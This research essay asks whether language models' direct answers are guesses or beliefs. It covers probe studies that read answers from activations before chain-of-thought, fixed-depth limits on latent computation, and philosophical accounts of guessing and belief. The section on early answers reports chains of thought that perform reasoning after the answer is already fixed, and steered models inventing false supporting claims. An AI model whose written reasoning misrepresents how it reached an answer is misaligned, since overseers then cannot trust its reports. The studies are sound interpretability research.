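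A model may also lack a suitable method for a question that takes very few steps. Detkov and colleagues gave the same models a list of the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The models could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, and they had no trouble linking two facts from the prompt. But they could name a point exactly two links away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. Two links are well within the look-ahead that Ma and Sojoudi's construction achieves with a few layers. The network task may be harder than linking two facts because each point has several neighbours, and the model has to keep track of them all and rule out points only one link away. Qwen3's failure to find the shortcut for the 60-position dial is probably the same kind of failure.

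The remaining possibility is that the model has a method and knows the facts but cannot retrieve one when it needs it. Greenblatt tested Opus 4.5 on chains of lookups, with a table for each hop in the prompt. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model got every two-hop and three-hop chain right and more than 75 percent of four-hop chains. When it had to recall the facts from memory, it did worse than Opus 4, which got only 31 percent of two-hop chains right. One pass of Opus 4.5 evidently has enough layers for three lookups, at least when it can copy each result from the text.

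How a model learned a fact also affects whether it can combine that fact with another. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed in combining an invented fact with one they already knew, although both tasks take the same number of steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly found that models generalised reliably when the second hop resembled those in their training and failed when it did not, even if they knew both facts.

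One possible explanation is the order of the layers. Suppose a pass identifies Texas at layer 40 of 60. It cannot go back down, so it can use only what layers 41 to 60 can retrieve about Texas. If the capital is stored only in lower layers, the model can answer "What is the capital of Texas?" but not the question about Dallas. If the model first writes "Texas", the word goes through all 60 layers, including those that store the capital. This explanation may be too simple, since *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the assumption that models resolve successive hops in successive layers.

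On this account, a retrieval failure still depends partly on depth, because the pass has enough layers for the number of steps but the fact is in the wrong ones. That could explain why a model succeeds on one question and fails on another with the same structure. Gemini 3 Pro gave the right flower for the state whose number is Pushkin's age at death (37, Nebraska). It gave the wrong flower when the number was the atomic number of nickel (28, Texas), although the Texas bluebonnet is at least as well known as Nebraska's flower.

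## Is the answer already inside the model before the reasoning is written?

For some questions, the answer is already inside the model. Researchers can often read a model's final answer from its activations before it has written any reasoning if the question mostly tests recall. But when a question takes several dependent steps, they usually find little or no trace of the answer until the model has worked through most of those steps in its chain of thought.

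This matters because a wrong direct answer has two possible explanations. The model may have worked out the right answer during the forward pass and then printed something else, or the pass may never have produced the right answer, so the direct answer could not have misreported it.

### A model that always answers "yes"

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe a model that computes an answer but fails to give it. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether conclusions followed from their premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and each of the others contained one change that made it invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent.

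They then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector and compares the result with a threshold. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, the probe scored the valid one higher 96 percent of the time, even for types of argument not in its training data.

Most of this information had also reached the model's output. "Yes" always scored higher than "no", so the model always printed "yes", but its lead was larger for the valid conclusion in 89 percent of such pairs. Requiring a bigger lead before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy to 81 percent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

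Larger models can have a similar bias. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) asked GPT-4.1 about the order of people in a line. When the prompt used "left" and "right", the model answered "yes" 78 percent of the time, although half the correct answers were "no". Its accuracy was 71 percent, compared with 93 percent when the prompt described the same orders with "in front of" and "behind". Jiang and Zhai did not examine the model's internals in this experiment, so the model may have computed an answer that the bias overrode, or it may have computed no answer and defaulted to "yes".

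Villuri and colleagues distinguish between the possibilities by comparing the model's output scores with a probe in cases where the printed answers are no better than chance.

| Do the output scores separate right from wrong? | Does a probe? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The pass computed the answer, but a bias towards one word hides it |
| No | Yes | The pass computed the answer, but the output does not use it |
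| No | No | There is no sign that the pass computed the answer |

They found an example of the last row in a task about an ant that moves around a grid. The model had to judge whether a stated final position was correct. Each wrong position was the right one for another path with the same number of moves, so the model couldn't tell from the position alone. On short paths, the output scores ranked 59 percent of pairs correctly and the probe 70 percent. On long paths, the figures were 54 and 58 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

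Finding the ant only requires adding up its moves, which a circuit of fixed depth can do. The model's failure on long paths therefore doesn't come from the TC0 bound. That failure also doesn't prove that the answer was absent, because a better probe might have found it.

### Why a probe cannot get around the limit

Under the assumption that gives the cup task its ceiling (the best accuracy any fixed-depth computation can reach), no simple probe can find the final order of the cups in the model's activations after a long random list of rearrangements. A good enough probe should find the order if a forward pass had worked it out and the model had merely failed to print it.

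A linear probe needs only a few levels of gates, since it adds up some numbers and compares the total with a threshold. A forward pass fits into a circuit of fixed depth, and adding the probe to the end makes the circuit only slightly deeper. He et al. prove more generally that any procedure that runs a transformer a fixed number of times, with fixed-depth computations in between, is itself a fixed-depth computation. This holds even if the procedure passes on whole activation vectors instead of tokens.

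If a probe could recover the result of a long list of even rearrangements 30 percent of the time, the model's layers and the probe together would be a fixed-depth method with 30 percent accuracy, but the ceiling for such methods is 1 in 60. Choosing a different layer, using more training data, or replacing the linear probe with a small neural network of fixed depth doesn't help. A probe that went through the list one entry at a time could find the answer, but it would be computing the answer itself rather than reading it from the model.

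Researchers often train probes to predict the model's eventual answer, whether or not it is correct. The limit still applies to these probes if the model reasons well. If the model's reasoned answers are right 95 percent of the time, a probe applied before the reasoning begins can match them at most about 7 percent of the time. The probe can find the correct answer only 1 time in 60, and it can match a wrong answer only in the 5 percent of cases where the model gives one.

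The argument has the same gaps as the theorems it rests on. For a short list, for example, a probe might well find an order that the model does not print. Once the model has started writing, its activations also depend on the written steps, so a probe can find any result reached in those steps.

### Early answers on recall questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought:

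- An attention probe takes a weighted average of the activations at all positions so far, and learns during training which positions to weight most.
- Forced answering makes the model choose an option at once.
- A text monitor, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the chain and names the option that the model seems to have settled on, or replies "N/A".

The experiments tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

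On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start of the chain, long before the monitor could. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90 percent throughout. One of these responses was to a question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence barely changed.

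On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. To measure the contrast with MMLU, the researchers calculated how quickly each method's accuracy rose over the chain and took the difference between the probe and the monitor. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference averaged 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. These figures compare rates of improvement, so 0.417 does not mean the probe was 42 points more accurate. The contrast between the benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

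A probe might learn to answer the questions itself. To check for this, the researchers trained one on random labels. It did no better than chance, but that was bound to happen, so the check shows little. Forced answering is better evidence because it doesn't use a probe. When the two methods disagreed at the start of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains, forced answering matched the final answer more often than the probe did. With GPT-OSS, the probe did better when they disagreed, but forced answering was still accurate early on. Both models would therefore usually have given their final answers if asked directly, which would have shown that the answers were available earlier than the written reasoning suggested.

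A few GPQA-Diamond answers were probably available early in DeepSeek-R1's chains. At the start of the chains, the probe and forced answering both missed the final answer about 40 percent of the time, whereas two independent random guesses would both miss about 56 percent of the time. Whether an answer is available early also depends on the model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe started near chance even on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain.

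An answer that a probe can read early may later change. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted the option that would be right for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 percent as the model went through the options. Once the reasoning took the difference between the versions into account, both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found a similar divide just before the chain begins. They tested five small models on four tasks, each with two possible answers. On three of the tasks, their probes almost always ranked correctly more than 90 percent of pairs of questions that the model went on to answer differently. On logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped most, the probes ranked between 69 and 88 percent correctly.

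They also tested whether the models used the information the probes had found. Pushing the activations in the probe's direction often reversed the answer, and sometimes the model made false claims to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. This is evidence that the direction influences the answer. But the researchers pushed the activations at every token, including the answer itself, so they may have changed the final choice of word rather than an earlier decision.

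### What a probe finds just before the model names a candidate

When a model is about to write a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe that seems to detect the model's decision may therefore be detecting only the next word. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) presents a test to distinguish the two.

DecisionDepth is a set of artificial puzzles in which the model has to pick one of several candidates, for example by following a chain of rules. Qwen3.5-4B was right on these puzzles 98.7 percent of the time after writing out its reasoning. Before it wrote anything, a probe found the final answer 17.8 percent of the time, compared with 18.0 percent for random guessing.

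They also trained several larger probes, with up to 6.3 million parameters, to see whether size would help. Accuracy on the training examples rose as high as 96 percent, but no probe got above 19.3 percent on new puzzles, because the larger probes had only memorised their examples.

Next, they took correct responses in which the model mentioned a wrong candidate before it first named the right one. They trained two probes on the activations one token before that wrong name, one to predict the next name and the other to predict the final answer. The table gives each probe's accuracy, with the guessing rate in brackets.

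| Model | Candidate about to be named | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

A probe could read the final answer in Qwen3.5-4B only when the model was about to write it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy was 18 percent sixteen tokens before the answer, 39 percent four tokens before and 86 percent one token before.

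In an exploratory experiment, researchers replaced a model's activations just before one candidate's name with its activations just before another candidate's name. The model then wrote the other name 70 percent of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent without the replacement. The activations that controlled the next name seem to have had little effect on the final answer.

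These results don't prove that the final answer was absent. The probe could detect an artificial answer signal added to the activations at a tenth of full strength, but a real signal could be weaker or take another form. Llama-3.1-8B's direct answers support the probe results, though. The model was right 17.8 percent of the time when it answered directly, almost exactly the guessing rate, and 51.1 percent of the time when it reasoned first. The puzzles have a depth of only two, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to explain the poor direct answers.

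Han and colleagues also report a counterexample. They tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, at points where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer. The probe for the final answer was 63 percentage points above its baseline, compared with only 23 points for the next-option probe. The final answer was already readable at 40 points above the baseline before the chain had mentioned any option.

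On the questions that Qwen3-8B eventually got wrong, the probe's prediction matched the model's final answer 80 percent of the time and the correct answer 12 percent of the time. The early signal therefore predicts what the model will answer, even when that answer is wrong.

Nobody has established why the two experiments gave different results. They used different models, questions, probes and positions, and an attempt to vary these separately failed because some probes did not train properly. The simplest explanation is that MMLU mostly tests recall, while the puzzles have to be worked out. The critique does not invalidate the early answers reported in *Reasoning Theater*, because they also appeared under forced answering. But it does show that a successful probe is not enough to establish that a model has made a decision.

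### How late a precise answer appears

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 12 kinds of task, from general knowledge to parity. One was Qwen3-32B, and the other was a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on those tasks. They trained a small network to predict a model's final answer from its activations at a single position in the chain of thought.

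In the parity task, the model goes through a sequence and works out whether a certain digit occurs an odd or even number of times. When they had counted all but the last digit, both models gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.51, no better than chance. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.94 for Qwen3-32B and 0.97 for the smaller model.

The TC0 bound does not require the answer to appear so late, since one pass could easily combine a running count with one more digit. The models seem to have learned to process the digits one at a time, in order. Their direct answers to parity questions were also close to random, so there is no sign that they computed an answer and failed to report it.

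On MMLU and a test of common-sense knowledge, the network could often predict the final answer near the start of the chain. But on almost every task, these early predictions were less accurate than the model's direct answers. Xu and colleagues interpret the early signal as a rough impression based on familiar patterns, with no worked-out plan behind it.

The signal is still useful for identifying questions that need no reasoning. In one experiment, Qwen3-32B skipped its chain of thought whenever the early prediction was confident enough. It did so on 16 percent of the common-sense questions, 12 percent of the MMLU questions and none of the parity questions, and its overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

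Some evidence that models settle on their answers late may reflect weak probes. In *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, linear probes on Gemma 3 27B, each reading only one position, stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens of chains that averaged 260. Boppana and colleagues tried linear probes of this kind on MMLU and got 32 percent accuracy, while an attention probe reached 88 percent on the same chains.

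The model's own scores avoid this problem. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) used them to track the preferred answer after each step of reasoning. Models often went from changing guesses to a stable, confident answer in a single step, well before the end of the chain. The remaining steps hardly changed the answer's probability.

A model can also have part of the solution before it is ready to answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studied calculations that involve carrying digits. Probes could read information about the carries at many points, but when forced to answer, the model usually became reliably correct only near the end of its reasoning.

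### Which questions have an answer waiting?

For a recall question, the answer is usually already inside the model before it writes any reasoning, and a direct answer normally matches it. The exceptions found so far come mainly from output biases, such as the small model's bias toward "yes". An experimenter can often detect these biases from the model's output scores, without a probe.

For puzzles like those in DecisionDepth, neither probes nor direct answers give any sign of a final answer before the reasoning starts. This could change with a better probe or a model trained to solve such puzzles in one pass. For long random lists of cup rearrangements, though, no amount of training and no fixed-depth probe would make the final order available if the conjecture is right.

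Even then, the model may already have computed part of the answer, because one pass can use parity to rule out 60 of the 120 orders. If the model prints one of those 60 anyway, a probe could show that the direct answer contradicts what the pass computed. But the probe could not identify which of the other 60 orders is correct, because the pass has not computed that.

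## What separates a guess from a belief?

A guess, unlike a belief, doesn't require taking the answer to be true. Philosophers disagree about what believing an answer requires beyond picking it. Some require a settled commitment that the believer is ready to rely on, while others think favouring an answer over its rivals can be enough, even if the answer is improbable.

Suppose someone has a long list of cup rearrangements and only enough time to count the odd ones. The count is even, which leaves 60 equally likely final orders. When told to name the order, the person says "blue, green, yellow, red, white". On most accounts, this person does not believe the cups are in that order, or could not rationally believe it. But the person has a credence of 1/60 in it, and has good grounds for that.

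### The eye test

Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, describes judgment as an all-or-nothing mental act that requires more than confidence above some threshold. People who judge well also assess, perhaps subconsciously, how likely they are to get the question right. Their chance of getting it right depends on their skill and on whether their condition and situation allow them to use it. If the risk of error is too high, they should suspend judgment, which means intentionally neither affirming nor denying.

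Sosa's book *Judgment and Agency* uses an eye test to distinguish judgment from reliability, an example that Carter quotes and discusses in *Sosa on Knowledge, Judgment and Guessing*. A patient reads out rows of letters that get smaller and smaller. Near the bottom, the patient is unsure whether a letter is an E or an F but keeps answering because the test requires it. The patient doesn't know that these answers are right every time, year after year.

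Sosa thinks the patient is still guessing. The patient tries to answer correctly but has no assurance that the answers are reliable. More confidence would not be enough, since therapy could make the patient more confident without providing better grounds. But if the patient learned that the answers for the bottom rows had always been right, the same eyesight could support a judgment.

Sosa counts the patient's correct guesses as a low grade of knowledge because they come from a real ability. Carter disagrees, arguing that guessing involves a kind of doubt that rules out knowledge. *A simpler model of judgment* challenges another part of Sosa's theory, the claim that judgment must aim at more than correctness to differ from guessing.

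On Sosa's account, the person with the cups is also guessing, and is right far less often than the patient. Anyone who assessed the risk would find that 59 of the 60 possible answers are wrong, and would suspend judgment about the order. The same person can judge that the final order is an even rearrangement of the starting order, because they know they can count.

The eye test also shows that how someone reaches an answer doesn't settle whether they are guessing. The patient's eyesight works, just as a forward pass may correctly follow a short list of rearrangements from start to finish. The model's answer could still be a guess in Sosa's sense if the model had no assessment of its own reliability.

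### Readiness to rely on an answer

Other strong accounts define belief by what the believer is ready to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists several dispositions that philosophers have associated with believing something, including agreeing when someone else says it, being surprised if it turns out to be false, and relying on it when carrying out plans.

Suppose there is a key under the red cup. One person believes that the order is "blue, green, yellow, red, white", and another has only guessed it. Both may lift the fourth cup first, so that choice alone cannot show which of them has the belief. The believer expects to find the key there and is surprised if it is missing. The guesser thinks there is a one in five chance that it is there and expects to lift more cups. If each wrong cup cost money, the believer would still go ahead, while the guesser might prefer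 not to play.

*Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (Holguín 2022) groups together several related accounts of what philosophers call full belief. On these accounts, fully believing something means being able to rule out the alternatives, being willing to assert it or reason from it, or being sure of it. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability* (Greco) defends one of the strictest accounts, which equates belief with a credence of 1. *On Believing and Being Convinced* (Silva) instead explains belief, opinion and certainty as different thresholds of conviction. A person who expects to be wrong 59 times in 60 doesn't meet any of these standards.

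### How little belief might take

In everyday speech, the standard for belief seems much lower. People can say "I believe it will rain, but I'm not sure" without sounding odd. *Belief is weak* (Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre, 2016) argues that believing something only requires thinking it likely, whereas asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence.

Even this standard seems to exclude the order of the cups, since a 1/60 chance does not make it likely. But Holguín argues that the standard can be lower still. Suppose A holds 48 of the 100 tickets in a lottery, and 52 other people hold one each. Someone asked who will win can reasonably say "I think A will", although A will probably lose. The same answer is reasonable if A holds 10 tickets out of 1,000 and 990 other people hold one each, because A's chance, though only 1 percent, is still higher than anyone else's. So a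 low credence, however low, does not prevent a person from rationally thinking something.

Holguín states his theory in terms of thinking, but he makes a strong case that thinking and believing are the same attitude. It is hard to make sense of someone who says "I think it's raining, but I wouldn't say I believe it is."

On this theory, a person thinks something if it follows from their guess about the question, together with whatever they are sure of. A guess can include several possible answers, but a rational guess must not leave out any answer that is at least as probable as one it includes. Suppose horses A, B, C and D have chances of 35, 30, 20 and 15 percent of winning a race. A person can rationally think that A will win, or only that A or B will, or only that D won't. They can also have no view. But it would be irrational to think only that the winner will be A or C, because this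 leaves out B, which is more likely to win than C.

This rule excludes naming a single order of the cups. All 60 orders are equally probable, so a guess that includes one must include them all, and the person can rationally think only that the cups are in one of the 60. Someone might still think the order is "blue, green, yellow, red, white", but that would be irrational.

A slightly higher probability for that order would change this conclusion. If its probability were 2 percent and each of the others had about 1.7 percent, the person could rationally think the cups were in that order.

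These examples also assume that the person has worked out only whether the list is even or odd. A perfectly rational agent who had seen the whole list would give the correct order a credence of 1, because the list determines that order.

### What makes a guess good?

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, explain such patterns as a trade between two aims. A guess should be likely to be true, but it should also be informative. They measure the expected value of a guess p about a question Q as

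value = P(p) × J^(Qₚ)

Here P(p) is the probability that the guess is true, and Qₚ is the share of the possible answers that the guess rules out. J, which is at least 1, represents how much the guesser values being informative. A true guess is worth J^(Qₚ) and a false one is worth nothing, so the expected value of a guess is P(p) × J^(Qₚ).

In their example, a student called Latif must choose between four law schools. Based on earlier applicants' choices, the probabilities are 38 percent for Yale, 30 for Harvard, 20 for Stanford and 12 for NYU. The table gives the value of four guesses for three settings of J.

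| Guess | Probability | Share of answers ruled out | J = 2 | J = 5 | J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 38% | 3/4 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 2.45 |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 1/2 | 0.96 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | 1/4 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| One of the four | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best guess is "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" when J is 2, "Yale or Harvard" when J is 5, and "Yale" when J is 12. "Harvard" alone is never the best guess, because "Yale" is just as informative and more likely to be true.

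With the cups, the person knows that 60 orders are possible. A guess that lists k of them has a probability of k/60 and rules out the rest, so its value is

value = (k/60) × J^(1 − k/60)

Narrowing an answer from two orders to one halves the probability of being right but rules out only one more of the 60 orders. This is worthwhile only if J^(1/60) is at least 2, so J must be at least 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. In general, picking one of n equally likely answers requires a J of at least 2ⁿ, which is 4 for calling a fair coin and 32 for naming the red cup's place.

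Dorst and Mandelkern set no upper limit on J. Unlike Holguín, they also accept guesses between tied answers, since it seems fine to guess that a fair coin will land heads. Their theory therefore permits naming one order as a guess, but only for someone who places a very high value on being informative. They add that people tend to avoid guesses that include one answer but leave out another that is equally likely, because there is no reason to prefer one such guess over another.

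The figure of 10¹⁸ depends on their formula, which other philosophers dispute. Skipper argues in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs* that the formula violates some plausible constraints on good guesses, and proposes a different way to trade accuracy against specificity. Linnemann and Azhar offer another alternative in *Better permissible guesses* (2024).

Dorst and Mandelkern also favour Holguín's idea that people believe whatever follows from their best guess, though they treat this as separable from their theory of guessing. If the two ideas are combined, the person could rationally believe that the order is "blue, green, yellow, red, white", provided J is high enough. Of the accounts considered here, this combination most readily allows the cup answer to count as a belief.

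### The same credences, different questions

Whether an answer counts as a belief on the weak view also depends on the question. In one of Holguín's examples, James Bond has a 40 percent chance of being in London and a 20 percent chance of being in each of Berlin, Frankfurt and Munich. Someone asked which city he is in can reasonably say "I think he's in London", but the natural answer to which country he is in is Germany. The credences are the same both times, but the second question groups the three German cities into one answer.

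The person who has counted the odd rearrangements can likewise have a view on some questions about the cups and none on others.

| Question | Best-supported answer | Credence in it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final order an even rearrangement of the starting order? | Yes | 1 |
| Is the order "blue, green, yellow, red, white"? | No | 59/60 |
| Is the red cup fourth? | No | 4/5 |
| Where is the red cup? | Five places tie | 1/5 each |
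| What is the final order? | 60 orders tie | 1/60 each |

On Holguín's theory, the person can rationally believe the first three answers, but not an answer that picks one place for the red cup or one order for all five. On a view that equates belief with being sure, only the first answer is clearly a belief.

The person names "blue, green, yellow, red, white" when told to give an order, but would say "no" if asked whether the cups are in that order. If both answers expressed beliefs the person held regardless of the question, those beliefs would contradict each other. A better explanation is that the person's credences never changed, and they named an order only because the first question required one.

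### What a credence of 1/60 is worth

Horowitz (2026), in *Guesswork*, uses guesses to explain what makes credences accurate, because a guess can be true or false and a credence of 0.6 is neither. In this theory, a guess is a forced choice between two propositions, made with the sole aim of choosing a true one. A person's credences license guessing whichever proposition has the higher credence, or either one if they are tied. Credences are accurate insofar as they license true guesses, counting only choices where exactly one of the two propositions is true.

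Guessing in this sense does not imply doubt, since someone who has to choose between "the moon is made of green cheese" and "an apple is a fruit" will be sure of the answer. Horowitz also does not assume that guessing is a kind of believing.

In the cup example, each question pairs the correct order with one of the 119 wrong ones. Someone who knows nothing about the list gives every order a credence of 1/120, so every pair is a tie. Someone who has counted the odd entries will choose the correct order in 60 pairs, because the count rules out the other order, and the remaining 59 are ties. The second person's credences are therefore more accurate on these questions, although neither person believes that the cups are in any particular order.

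Other forced choices can reveal differences in credence. In an example that Horowitz takes from Gabrielle Kerbel, Susan has a credence of 0.8 in a true proposition and Matthew has a credence of 0.6. They must choose between that proposition and "heads" for a coin with a 70 percent chance of landing heads. Susan chooses the proposition and Matthew chooses heads.

A lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning can play the same role for the cups. Suppose two people must each choose between "this ticket will win" and "the cups are in this order", and the order given is the correct one. The first, whose credence in that order is 1/60, chooses the order, while the second, whose credence is 1/120, chooses the ticket. If the ticket loses, only the first person has guessed correctly. That person also gives 1/60 to each of 59 wrong orders, which can count against them on other questions, but they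 have rightly ruled out another 60.

The credence of 1/60 is also well founded, because the count supports it and it matches how often an order picked this way would be right. Someone who named the same order with a credence of 0.95 and no further evidence would be badly overconfident. Two people can therefore give the same answer with very different credences. They can also have the same credences and name different orders without disagreeing about anything.

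Calling the person's answer "only a guess" therefore means that they don't take it to be true. They still have a credence in it, and they may fully believe that the cups are in one of the 60 even orders. The same description applies to the model if a forward pass spreads its probability equally over those 60 orders and if such probabilities are credences.

### Does a forced choice create a belief?

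The weak view may count too many guesses as beliefs. A pupil who doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question still has to tick a box, and one option may seem slightly more likely than the others. If having a best guess were enough for belief, a completed exam paper would be a list of the pupil's beliefs, including answers the pupil would disown right after the exam.

Holguín can reply that having a leading candidate doesn't require anyone to believe it. In the lottery where A holds 48 tickets, "I don't know" is as reasonable as "I think A will win", and it seems reasonable even if A holds 99 of the 100. Dorst and Mandelkern similarly distinguish between stating a guess and having one. If someone threatens to punch you unless you name the exact number of jellybeans in a jar, you should name a number, such as 457, even if you have almost no idea how many there are and don't think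 the answer is 457.

An instruction to "give only the final order" works the same way. It rules out "I don't know" and "one of these 60", so the answerer has to name a single order whatever they think. So even on the weak view, a forced answer need not express a belief.

This defence makes it hard to say what a belief consists in. According to Holguín, two people can have the same credences and accept the same bets, yet one may think that horse A will win while the other has no view. The first has chosen an answer, possibly subconsciously, much as someone asked to call a coin chooses heads or tails. The only relevant difference in their behaviour is what they are willing to say they think. An answer format that doesn't allow "I don't know" hides that difference.

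It is also unclear what would count as such a choice in a language model. When 60 orders are equally probable, the sampling procedure picks one at random after the forward pass has finished. This does not seem much like a choice by the model, since separate software makes the random draw.

### Does the strong view leave out ordinary opinions?

People have opinions about the weather, elections, unsolved murders and mathematical conjectures without being sure of them. They would not state these opinions as facts or risk much on them. If belief requires that kind of commitment, many of these opinions are not beliefs, although people ordinarily call them beliefs.

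In *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, Clarke replies that everyday speech gives mixed evidence about whether belief is weak. Hawthorne and colleagues rely on two linguistic tests that "believe" and "think" are supposed to pass, but Clarke identifies several other ordinary expressions for attributing belief that fail both. So even if "believe" refers to a weak attitude, ordinary speakers may also have a strong notion of belief.

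Goodman and Holguín (2022), in *Thinking and being sure*, accept both attitudes and argue that each is connected to action in its own way. Being sure, as they understand it, does not require absolute certainty. People are sure, for example, of their own names and where they were born.

Sosa also allows for beliefs that guide action without any reflection on their reliability, so his demanding conditions for judgment do not rule out every ordinary belief. Some opinions do not meet those conditions and so are not judgments. According to *A Limitation on the Agency Involved in Judgment*, Sosa's point is that when the evidence only weakly favours an answer, people are willing to guess it but not to judge that it is true.

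The two sides would therefore disagree about a direct answer with a clear lead but a low probability. Suppose one order of the cups has a probability of 20 percent and each of the other 59 has about 1.4 percent. On Holguín's theory, an agent with those credences can rationally believe that the cups are in the leading order. On the strong view, the agent cannot, because it should not rely on an answer that is wrong four times in five.

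But the point about ordinary opinions does not support counting the original cup answer as a belief. Someone who thinks it will rain favours rain over dry weather, and someone who backs a horse at 35 percent favours it over each of the other horses. But the person who says "blue, green, yellow, red, white" has no more reason to favour that order than any of the other 59.

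## Can an agent believe an answer it has not yet computed?

Someone who has read a long list of cup rearrangements but has not worked through it has all the information needed to determine the final order. Most people would say that this person doesn't yet believe the cups are in that order, even though they could work it out. But the standard formal model of belief implies that they already believe it. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to avoid this result, and most of them imply that an agent has to compute an answer before believing it.

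One example is enough to compare the proposals. Suppose a language model is almost always right about long random lists when it writes out the order after each entry, but does no better than chance when it answers directly. Suppose also that the model can have beliefs, including about what the list contains.

### How the standard model makes everyone omniscient

The standard model of belief goes back to Hintikka and von Wright and uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Bjerring and Skipper explain in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* that, in this model, an agent believes a proposition if and only if it is true in every world compatible with the agent's beliefs.

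If a person believes the starting order and the list, both are the same in all of those worlds. Applying the list to the starting order gives only one result, so the final order is also the same in all of them. By the definition, the person believes the cups end up in that order. In the same way, anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic believes every theorem that follows from them. Hintikka called this the problem of logical omniscience. Stalnaker pointed out that the problem goes well beyond mathematics, because a logically omniscient agent could never learn anything by thinking over facts it already had.

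Bjerring and Skipper show that the obvious repair, saying that people believe only the easy consequences of their beliefs, doesn't work. An agent that believes every easy consequence of its beliefs believes everything it could reach in easy steps, however many steps there are. The order after the first entry is an easy consequence of the starting order and the list, so the person believes it. The order after the second entry is an easy consequence of that, so the person believes it too, and so on to the end of the list.

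So anyone who doesn't believe the final order must be missing some easy consequence. The philosopher Mark Jago accepts this but argues that it is never definite which one. That is hard to accept in the case of someone who hasn't started on the list, because they plainly haven't worked out the order after the first entry.

### Implicit belief and readiness to believe

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, distinguished two kinds of belief that the standard model treats as one. An agent implicitly believes whatever follows from its beliefs, but explicitly believes only what it actually holds, and explicit belief obeys a weaker logic. On this view, the language model implicitly believes the right order as soon as it accepts the list, but doesn't explicitly believe it before it writes the chain.

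Implicit belief depends only on the premises, though. A model that could not follow two rearrangements, even in writing, would implicitly believe the right answer too, so implicit belief doesn't distinguish models that can work out the answer from models that can't. Bjerring and Skipper object that under a weaker logic, the agent still believes everything that follows in that logic, however long the derivation.

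In 1994, the philosopher Robert Audi drew a different distinction, between having a belief and being disposed to form one. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, because they have stored the fact in memory. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives an example that fits being disposed to form a belief. You have probably never considered whether 83,190 is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers), but you can say at once that it is. In Audi's terms, you were disposed to believe this but did not believe it until the question came up.

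A list of two rearrangements may be like 83,190 for a capable model, since the question itself triggers a forward pass that produces the order. With a long list, the model first has to produce many intermediate results, none of which it has when the question arrives. It is better described as able to find out the order than as disposed to believe it. A person with a library card can similarly find out what is in any of the library's books, but nobody would say they are disposed to believe all of it.

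The model would also accept the right order if someone showed it the derivation, but this doesn't show that it already had a belief about the final order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers associate believing a proposition with certain dispositions, including a readiness to accept whatever one is shown to follow from it. So the model's readiness to accept the order may only be part of believing the list.

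### Belief as the output of an algorithm

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, build the agent's method of calculation into the description of its state. The state is a pair (A, ℓ), where A is an algorithm and ℓ is the agent's data. For a proposition φ, the definition is

the agent algorithmically knows φ if and only if A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes"

The algorithm can also return "No", meaning that the agent does not know φ, or "?", meaning that it cannot compute whether it knows φ. Halpern and colleagues note that this is a notion of belief, despite its name, because an algorithm can return "Yes" when φ is false. They call an algorithm sound if its "Yes" and "No" outputs are always correct.

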